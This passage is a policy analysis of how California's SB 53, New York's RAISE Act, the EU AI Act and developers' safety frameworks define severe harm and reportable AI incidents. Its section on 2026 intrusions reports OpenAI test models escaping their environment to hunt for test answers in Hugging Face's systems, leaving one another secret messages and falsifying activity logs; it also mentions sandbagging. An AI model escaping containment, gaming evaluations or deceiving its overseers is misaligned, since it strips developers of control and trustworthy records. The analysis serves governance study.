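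OpenAI's conduct supports both sides. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, the company announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. Lawsuits and bad publicity may well have contributed, though OpenAI did not attribute the change to them. But the announcement came almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, and SB 53 would let the company drop the tests unless its published framework committed to them.

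## Which events must be reported

SB 53 also requires developers to report events covered by a separate term, "critical safety incident". One injury is sometimes enough to trigger this duty, but only if it happened in a particular way.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists four:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or tampering with or theft of those weights, that results in death or bodily injury
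- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

Weight theft and loss of control become reportable once one person dies or suffers a bodily injury. The injury need not be serious, so a broken finger would probably qualify. In the earlier example of a faulty update to medical equipment, it is debatable whether 70 injuries in 70 homes were one incident, but the first injury would be enough to require a report. This assumes that a model ignoring its user counts as "loss of control", which the act does not define.

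Developers don't have to report the theft of a model's weights until somebody gets hurt, and by then they may be unable to connect the injury to the theft. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that developers should have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results.

Most of the deaths that families have linked to chatbots involve neither theft nor loss of control. If a chatbot encourages a user's suicide, its developer can still shut it down or retrain it. The death would probably not count as a critical safety incident, even if many similar deaths had already occurred.

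Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer finds a foreseeable and material risk that someone will use its model to make a nerve agent and kill hundreds of people. Someone does make the agent, but kills 12. Arnold and Llerena take the statute to require harm on the full catastrophic scale, so the developer would not have to report the incident. But this part of the statute refers only to "harm" and gives no number. A lawyer could argue that the risk has materialised and that the 12 deaths resulted from it. That reading suits the purpose of incident reporting, but Arnold and Llerena's is probably more natural, since people don't usually say that a catastrophic risk has materialised when the catastrophe hasn't happened.

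Deception is the only item on the list that requires no harm. It counts only if the model deceives its developer, rather than users or outside companies, and the deception increases catastrophic risk. The single-incident condition therefore applies indirectly, through the definition of catastrophic risk. If a model hid from its developer that it was taking small sums from thousands of accounts, the developer could argue that these were separate thefts, none of them catastrophic, and that hiding them had not increased catastrophic risk.

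### Deadlines in California and New York

California requires every frontier developer, including those with less than $500 million in revenue, to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also submit reports through the same confidential portal.

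When a critical safety incident puts even one person in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't require a developer to alert anyone about a user who seems close to suicide.

New York and Illinois define the term in the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena. New York's deadline is 72 hours, and IRMI explains that the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reasonable-belief trigger may matter more than the shorter deadline. If engineers found records on 1 March suggesting that a model out of their control had injured someone, and confirmed it on 20 March, New York's 72 hours could start on 1 March. In California, the developer could argue that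 it discovered the incident only on 20 March and had until 4 April to report it.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
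- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death meets this definition, which doesn't require the system to have engaged in any listed type of dangerous conduct. The clause on fundamental rights also covers harms that involve no injury or property loss, such as unlawful discrimination against job applicants.

The definition refers to AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, while the companies here supply the models inside them. Article 55 links the two by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets fixed reporting deadlines, which run from when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

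| Event | Deadline for the first report under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. They have more time to report a death than a hacked server, probably because an attack can spread while officials wait to hear about it, and because establishing a model's part in a death takes longer.

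Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches as such, so the Code is broader on that point than the definition it applies. The Code also states that harm to health includes mental health. SB 53 leaves open whether harm to mental health counts toward catastrophic risk, but its phrase "bodily injury" probably excludes such harm from incident reports.

The two systems therefore disagree about fairly ordinary cases, assuming that the company knows of its model's involvement:

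| Event | California | EU, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
| A model out of its developer's control breaks one person's finger | Report within 15 days | Probably no report |
| A chatbot contributes to one user's suicide | Probably no report | Report within 10 days |
| A model's hiring advice breaches EU equality law | No report | Report within 15 days |

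The Code also uses the term "near miss", which essentially means a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss doesn't need its own report, but if a serious incident occurs, the report on it should describe any related patterns the signatory has noticed, which can include individual or combined data on near misses. A company that reported one suicide might therefore also have to disclose that its monitoring had found 400 similar conversations in which the user survived unharmed.

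Signatories may also cover several similar serious incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period, but each incident must qualify as serious on its own.

### The test intrusions of 2026

Several events in 2026 tested these definitions. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing their hacking ability in a closed environment, which they left to look for the test's answers in Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it with the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

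Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also entered outside companies' systems. Mission Local reports that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier intrusion into a German website in May.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face case "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local adds that the law didn't cover the other intrusions either. Snow is clearly right about three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind, deception, is a closer question with three parts.

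One part is whether the models deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena considered this uncertain because the models might just have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they did. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that, according to Mission Local, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception considerably stronger than when Snow testified.

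California's law excludes incidents in evaluations from its reporting duty only if they involve deception and the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. Press reports described the exclusion more broadly. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

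Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining requirement, that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. They point out that almost any improvement in a model's capabilities increases the possible harm, and that this intrusion fell far short of mass casualties. But it is reasonable to argue that the requirement was met, because SB 53's list of conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the models had just done both. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the incident as one of two developments that "underscored the growing risks" from more capable systems. Having written this in August, OpenAI would have some difficulty arguing that the same event demonstrated no material increase in risk. Still, the statute requires an increased risk of $1 billion in damage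 from a single incident, which a growing risk of hacking doesn't necessarily imply.

The European rules fit the Hugging Face intrusion better, though not perfectly. The intrusion probably doesn't meet Article 3(49)'s definition of a serious incident unless the models took personal data, which might have breached obligations that protect fundamental rights. It is much easier to classify as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the Code would require OpenAI, as a signatory, to report within five days. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has only the Act's vaguer duty to report without undue delay.

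The AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could invoke the exemption because at least one of the models was unreleased. The drafters probably didn't foresee the question of whether a test that was meant to stay in a closed environment counts as real-world testing once the models have broken into a real company.

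OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. It also let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity and did not let them assess its safeguards. The public still learned far more than a California incident report would have had to contain, and that report would have been confidential.

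Voluntary disclosure is weak because a company can choose which events to disclose, as the delay over the German website suggests. Arnold and Llerena also object that the statute requires developers to establish deception and increased risk before they report, even though much of a report's purpose is to help establish them. They would require a report when an event is surprising, reveals advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or exposes a failure of safety measures. They argue that this broader duty would add little work because the reports are so short.

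OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November the state published recommendations that include more incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites models that escaped their test environments and the prospect of AI that designs its own successors as reasons for the recommendations. A law aimed at those dangers could lower the threshold for alarming events and still leave out small harms to many users.

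### What the reports can show about cumulative harm

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of critical safety incidents for the Legislature and the governor. This will probably be the main public record of these events, because individual reports are exempt from public records requests. The office can share reports with legislators, but CalMatters (2025) notes that these may be redacted to protect what companies call trade secrets.

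The summary can include only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. If the office keeps to its view of the Hugging Face intrusion, the best-known AI safety failure of 2026, the first edition will leave it out. That edition will also leave out the frauds that the FBI counts and most suicides linked to chatbots. A family could report a suicide through the public portal, but the office doesn't have to review reports from the public, and the death would probably not meet the definition of a critical safety incident anyway. The summary could therefore list no incidents even if hundreds of deaths had been linked to AI.

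It could reveal repeated injuries from models that nobody controls, which are one kind of cumulative harm. If 30 people were injured this way in separate events over a year, each event would be reportable, and the total might alarm legislators even though no single event had come close to 50 casualties. But the information must be "anonymized and aggregated". If the office published only the total, readers couldn't tell whether one model had caused all 30 injuries or 30 models had caused one each, and these cases would require different responses.

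New York's first annual report is due a year later, from 1 January 2028. Its scope is broader, because the state's office can add any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety and recommend changes to the RAISE Act. The office could therefore describe harms below the threshold or propose a different way of counting them.

European reports could show more, since a single death qualifies and companies should mention related near misses. But they still depend on someone suspecting that the model played a part. In the earlier example of 100 scattered deaths a year from bad medical advice, the provider might hear of two or three, and would report those. The rest would look like ordinary deaths to everyone involved. Finding them would mean comparing death rates among users and non-users, which a duty to report incidents doesn't require.

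A threshold low enough to capture every warning sign would produce more reports than any state office could review. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For harms this common, a developer could instead submit periodic totals, much as some medical-device makers do for recurring faults. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic, aggregated reporting for many AI incidents, mainly to reduce costs and to avoid punishing companies that look for problems. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. That information will reveal cumulative harm only if the state asks for rates as well as events.

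## How developers define severe harm in their own frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Unlike California's SB 53, it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If the definition means at least 2,000 people or $200 billion, its thresholds are about 40 and 200 times those in SB 53.

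None of the four hypothetical cases tested earlier against California's definition would reach OpenAI's threshold, including the pathogen case with 400 deaths and serious illnesses. SB 53 still requires large developers to assess risks of that size, even if their own frameworks set a higher threshold. But the developers' thresholds matter too, because companies use these frameworks to decide which capabilities to test most carefully and when to delay a model.

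Cumulative harm could in principle reach OpenAI's threshold, because the definition has no time limit either. A model that caused 100 scattered deaths a year would reach 2,000 after 20 years. Fraud losses would take more than two centuries to reach $200 billion at the 2025 rate, when victims reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI.

### Five companies' definitions

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined catastrophe as devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The policy gave figures similar to OpenAI's, but only as examples. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company set capability levels, matched each with safeguards, and promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. In the 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might pose risks but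 thought it didn't yet understand those risks well enough to make commitments.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of what it calls its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 of the framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and rules for risk reports and their outside review.

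Meta has described catastrophe in words instead of numbers. Its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, from 2025, covered outcomes with a large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effect on humanity. In April 2026, Meta announced a successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The new framework's thresholds depend on whether a model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario that could produce a catastrophic outcome.

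xAI came closest to the statutory figures. Its draft framework of February 2025 called for heightened safeguards against a foreseeable and non-trivial risk that weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure would cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 used the same two numbers in July 2025, before legislators halved the casualty figure. xAI's adopted framework of August 2025 covers malicious use and loss of control.

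Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to severe harm but gives no figure for it. Its third version, from September 2025, is the only one of the five frameworks below with a capability threshold for manipulation.

| Framework | People | Money | Single event required? | Speed or reversibility | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | Removed in 2025 |
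| Anthropic, September 2023 | Thousands dead, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | No | No condition | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No figure | No figure | No | No condition | Has a threshold |
| Meta, 2025 | No figure | No figure | No | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | No threshold |
| xAI, draft of February 2025 | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion | Not explicitly, but refers to "events" | No condition | No threshold |

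The 2025 framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, concentrates instead on risks that its customers already face, including discriminatory decisions and insecure code. One unfair hiring decision or insecure program is far from a catastrophe, but a developer that tests for such faults will learn something about harms that accumulate over many incidents.

### OpenAI's five criteria

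OpenAI's severity threshold is one of five tests for deciding which capabilities it will follow most closely. It calls these "Tracked Categories", and the 2025 framework has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that is:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** It can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
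3. **Severe.** A plausible scenario would cause harm above the severity threshold.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could have brought about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using existing tools, such as those of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

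OpenAI tests new frontier models for every tracked capability before release, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. Before release, a model at the "High" level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the "Critical" level must also have them during development.

The fifth criterion excludes much cumulative harm that the definition of severe harm covers. Suppose the bad medical advice in the earlier example kills 3,000 of the model's billion users in a year, instead of 100. The total exceeds OpenAI's casualty figure, and the causal path is plausible. Bad medical advice is old, but no single adviser in 2021 had a billion patients, so the risk may be net new. OpenAI could test the advice for errors, though the number of deaths those errors cause would be harder to estimate.

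In the fifth criterion, "the outcome" could mean each death or the total of 3,000. The total is the more natural reading, because only the total is severe in OpenAI's sense. The medical deaths would then fail the criterion, much as they fail California's single-incident condition. They built up over a year, and the company could have prevented most of them by correcting the model after the first few cases. If the outcome were each death, the example would pass, because each death is immediate and irreversible.

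The two conditions differ because a slow harm can satisfy OpenAI's criterion if nobody can undo it. The company's AI self-improvement category, for example, can apply without any single event killing anyone. OpenAI tracks it partly because the risk is "potentially irremediable". One sign of the Critical level is research running at five times its 2024 speed for several months, because new risks could then emerge faster than people can identify and control them.

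OpenAI also considers repeated events within the areas it covers. It associates High biological and chemical capability with the risk of an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks. For cybersecurity, it refers to the volume of attacks.

Another category, autonomous replication, concerns a model that can survive, copy itself and acquire resources on its own. It includes illegal activities that "collectively" cause severe harm, so separate harms are added together. An agent that stole a small amount from each of millions of accounts could qualify if the total reached hundreds of billions of dollars. But autonomous replication is only a "Research Category", meaning that OpenAI is still developing its account of the threat and ways to measure it.

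### The criterion's origin in Meta's framework

OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its own five criteria. Meta had listed four: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI added measurability, replaced "catastrophic" with its own definition of severe harm, and kept the wording of "instantaneous or irremediable" almost unchanged.

Meta described its framework as one part of a wider programme for governing AI, so a risk that did not meet its criteria could still come under another policy. OpenAI says the same about its own safety work. This division is reasonable, but the other policies may not require the company to test for a harm before release or hold back a model that might cause it. The treatment of persuasion, for example, changed substantially when a company moved it from one policy to another.

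### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated models from low to critical in four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model rated critical for persuasion could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

Those ratings could stop a release, because OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). A model still rated "high" for persuasion after safeguards would therefore have been held back, even if it was harmless in every other category.

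The April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the framework. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would deal with the risk in three other ways:

- the Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave
- restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying
- investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations

OpenAI can apply the Model Spec while training a model, which can prevent some manipulation before release. The other two methods mostly work after release, when OpenAI can look for people breaking its rules. None of the three sets a level of persuasive capability at which OpenAI must withhold a model. OpenAI said it would continue to study persuasion and emotional wellbeing, but the framework no longer required a persuasion test before release.

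OpenAI gave two reasons for excluding persuasion from its framework. It believes many problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and mentions its work on standards and state legislation for labelling where content comes from. It also says the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not fit the criteria.

The first reason is a weak argument for removing the category, because a developer can support a social remedy and still measure how much its next model would add to the problem. Societies also need to prepare for pandemics, and OpenAI's guidelines for the most dangerous biological capabilities include contributing to that preparation, but OpenAI still tests its models for those capabilities.

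The second reason is harder to assess because OpenAI doesn't specify which criterion persuasion fails. Measurability can't be the whole explanation, since the company had been rating models for persuasion under the old framework. It also created Research Categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but aren't ready for full tracking, and it didn't include persuasion among them. OpenAI's reference to a specific definition of severe harm suggests it thought persuasion was too unlikely to cause thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The speed of the harm may also have mattered, because propaganda usually works gradually.

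Under OpenAI's definition, as under California's, damage to an election is not severe harm in itself. It would count only if someone could connect it to a war, a collapse in public health or an economic crisis. Removing the fifth criterion would not change that.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI is revising the framework. On 18 August 2026 it said the document would "evolve", after the Hugging Face intrusion and early signs that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a full rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. The 2023 date fits the framework's basic approach better than its criteria, which OpenAI introduced in 2025.

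In August, OpenAI described changes to how it trains and contains its models, including stronger isolation from the internet, wider monitoring, and more evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The company did not mention the definition of severe harm, the five criteria or persuasion.

OpenAI continued to use the existing framework in the meantime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", referring to structured safety arguments for training runs.

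OpenAI's news feed, *Safety*, lists an updated Model Spec but no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers containment, monitoring and safeguards from research to release. The definition of severe harm and the five criteria therefore appear to be unchanged, and persuasion remains outside the framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation in response to European rules, but OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

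### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its own. A critical capability level is a point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" over its interactions with people, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

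This wording could cover cumulative harm, such as injuries caused when a model changes the medical decisions of a million unconnected people. The threshold doesn't require the harm to come from one incident, happen quickly or be irreversible.

Evidence that a model substantially changes beliefs or behaviour would be difficult to collect. To show a change in beliefs, a developer would need to compare people who talked with the model to similar people who did not. A test of behaviour would also need to record what people did, since someone can agree with a chatbot and then ignore its advice. "Systematically" suggests an effect that recurs across people or conversations, so one success, however large, would not be enough.

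Even a good experiment would not show whether the last part of the threshold was met. If a model persuaded 8% more participants to choose a worse savings plan, the developer would still have to estimate how many real users would ask about savings, how much they would lose, and how many would have made the same mistake without AI. The estimate could easily vary tenfold depending on the assumptions, which is a serious weakness in a threshold with no figure for "severe scale".

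Google DeepMind called this manipulation threshold exploratory, which seems appropriate. The threshold is so uncertain that it may never lead the company to delay a model, but it does oblige the company to look for evidence about manipulation. Repeated tests could show whether new models are becoming more manipulative, even if nobody can convert the results into deaths or financial losses.

### The case for a high threshold

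OpenAI says that it chose a high severity threshold so that the gravest risks would receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude". For a Critical capability, the framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Such a halt would make little sense for a fault that engineers could correct quickly.

The criteria also make the framework easier to test. If OpenAI defines a dangerous hacking capability in advance and designs tests for it, its staff and outside experts can debate whether a model has reached that level, which they couldn't do with a promise to consider every effect on society. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which is evidence that testable thresholds can influence a company's decisions.

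Developers also have good reason to pay special attention to sudden or irreversible harm, because testing before release is more valuable when they can't fix the problem afterward. A company can't recall a pathogen the way it can correct a chatbot after the first reports of bad advice.

The objection to OpenAI making all five criteria necessary is that a risk can fail because it is slow or hard to test, even when its scale would justify concern. Neither speed nor measurability determines how severe a harm is. The lack of a reliable test shows only that the developer doesn't know how large the risk is, and 3,000 deaths are just as severe over a year as in an afternoon.

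The argument from speed also assumes that somebody will notice a slow harm in time to correct it. Scattered deaths can easily go unnoticed, and if the 3,000 deaths from medical advice did, an available remedy would help no one. A test before release might be a developer's best warning of such harms.

OpenAI could keep its high severity threshold but use measurability and speed to decide how to respond to a risk rather than whether it counts. It might set a capability limit for a sudden, testable danger, and use experiments and long-term monitoring for a slow or poorly understood one. The company already does something similar with sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than in real use. It can't measure that capability well enough to track it fully, so its framework calls for testing methods that overcome the problem or a conservative estimate of what the model can do.

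## How the EU AI Act defines systemic risk

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Unlike OpenAI's framework, it doesn't set a number of casualties or require the harm to be sudden or irreversible. Unlike California's law, it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. Under Article 3(65), in the European Commission's list of definitions, a systemic risk must meet three requirements:

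1. **Capability.** The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
2. **Impact.** It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because many people use the models (their "reach") or because of harm, whether actual or reasonably foreseeable, to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. **Spread.** It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them.

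Because the definition doesn't mention incidents, a provider has no basis for treating separate harms as separate risks. The 100 deaths from bad medical advice in the earlier example would together be a negative effect on public health, even though the victims were unconnected. The definition doesn't specify whether 100 deaths, or 10,000, would be a significant impact.

### The capability requirement

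Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as models improve, so a capability that qualifies today may no longer qualify in two years.

The word "specific" is probably the biggest obstacle to covering cumulative harm. Weaker models also give bad medical advice, presumably more often, so a provider could argue that the resulting deaths are not specific to its model's advanced capabilities. The best reply is that people rely more on a model that is usually right. A better model could make fewer mistakes per answer and still cause more deaths, because more patients would follow its advice without checking it. This is plausible, but a regulator would need evidence of how patients behave as well as the model's test scores.

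The EU's capability requirement and California's list of dangerous conduct both limit their laws to dangers that advanced AI makes worse. But California's list is closed, while a provider in Europe has to consider any harm that a high-impact capability might cause.

### Reach as a source of risk

The definition refers to the "Union market" even though it concerns health and fundamental rights, probably because the EU's authority to pass the Act rests mainly on its power to harmonise rules for the single market. A court is unlikely to require proof that a public health problem reduced trade.

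A model's reach can satisfy the impact requirement without evidence of a particular effect on health or safety. The Act defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, so reach can't make a harmless model risky. But if a harm is possible, the number of people exposed to it can make it significant. This is supported by the Act's *Recital 110*, under which systemic risks increase with "model reach" as well as with capabilities.

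*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, explains how reach could produce cumulative harm. Chatbots influence what information their users see and how it is framed. One example is a model that argues against AI regulation whenever somebody asks about it. If the model had 100 million users and changed the mind of one in 1,000, it would change 100,000 minds in the same direction, even though no single conversation would matter much. The study's other examples include gender stereotypes in creative writing, a tilt towards American cultural norms, and misleading answers about climate change.

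Röttger and colleagues think these risks are less severe than those from frontier capabilities, because reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", but are almost certainly materialising already. They infer that the risks are materialising from how many people use the models, not from measured effects on users. Their view of severity is more plausible for the biases they discuss than for medical advice, where a tiny rate of fatal errors among a billion users could kill thousands.

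They also point out that a model can cause harm through its reach without being highly capable, which is hard to reconcile with the capability requirement. Suppose a cheap, mediocre chatbot becomes the most popular in Europe. Recital 111 supports treating its model as one with systemic risk, because it refers to high-impact capabilities "or" a significant impact due to reach. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating models, presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. But Article 3(65) ties the risk itself to high-impact capabilities. The Commission could therefore designate the model and then face an argument that its main danger isn't a systemic risk.

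Röttger and colleagues propose measuring a model's reach by the number of people who interact with it directly each month. They exclude people who only see its output, because otherwise almost every internet user would count. This is a sensible reporting rule, but it leaves out a pensioner who gets a call from a cloned voice and a voter who watches a fabricated video. Harm to such people would have to qualify as a systemic risk through its negative effects on safety, rights or society.

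### Where the law mentions democracy and public debate

Democracy, elections and public debate appear in the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain the reasons for it, but not in Article 3(65). Recital 110 lists negative effects on "democratic processes" among the systemic risks that models could pose, along with the spread of false content and disinformation that threatens democratic values.

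Recitals 120 and 136 also mention "civic discourse", but in connection with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 136 Importance of transparency for the implementation of the AI Regulation*, labelling AI-generated content will help very large online platforms and search engines meet their DSA duties, which cover risks to democratic processes, civic discourse and elections. Recital 120, on the same site, uses almost the same words. Neither recital makes civic discourse part of the definition that applies to model providers.

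Recitals have limited legal weight. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and can't justify departing from a law's provisions. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear wording, as long as the result doesn't clearly contradict the text. Because "society as a whole" is such a broad phrase, recital 110 can easily support reading it to include elections. It would be harder to use recitals 120 and 136 to show that model providers must assess effects on public debate. A provider could even argue that legislators deliberately mentioned civic discourse only for platforms.

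The DSA mentions these harms in its binding text. Under Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), very large platforms and search engines must assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of the relevant provisions, lists among these risks negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" and serious negative consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being.

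| Text | What it mentions | Legal force | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Fundamental rights and "society as a whole" | Binding | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| AI Act, recital 110 | Democratic processes, disinformation | Guides interpretation | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| AI Act, recitals 120 and 136 | Democratic processes, civic discourse, elections | Guides interpretation | Very large platforms and search engines, under the DSA |
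| DSA, Article 34 | Civic discourse, elections | Binding | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 1 | Democratic processes, freedom of expression and information | Voluntary | Companies that sign |

Civic discourse is broader than elections. *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, a textbook chapter, describes it as the environment in which people form political views, including which political content they see. A chatbot that slowly narrowed the range of opinions its users saw could damage civic discourse even in a year without elections.

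A case discussed in the same chapter shows why a definition based on proven effects would be of little use here. Opposition parties in Russia complained that hostile television coverage had made the 2003 parliamentary elections unfree. The European Court of Human Rights (2012) accepted that coverage must have some effect on voters, but repeated its earlier finding that tracing votes to excessive publicity was "very difficult, if not impossible". Article 3(65) avoids part of this problem because it covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, so a provider needs to know only that its model could reasonably be expected to do damage, not that it changed a result.

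On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with the designation, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

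The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that most people use the chat function, which doesn't necessarily search the web. They argue that chat could still be covered as a "related system", whose design Article 34 requires companies to assess. This matters for delusions and suicide because the harmful exchanges are usually long private conversations rather than searches.

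Even a binding duty to assess risks to civic discourse may produce little useful analysis. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, reviewed the risk assessments that Meta, TikTok, X and Google published in November 2024 and found good practice on civic discourse and elections "exceedingly rare" and often limited in scope. The groups campaign on these issues and may judge companies strictly, but their finding is a reason not to assume that companies will study a harm well because a law's operative text mentions it.

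### The risks listed in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice gives the definition more content. In Appendix 1 of the safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turn the Act's list of negative effects into five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples include major accidents, but also many harms that usually accumulate:

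- damage to public mental health
- discrimination and loss of privacy
- threats to economic security
- damage to democratic processes
- concentration of power
- false, hateful or radicalising content

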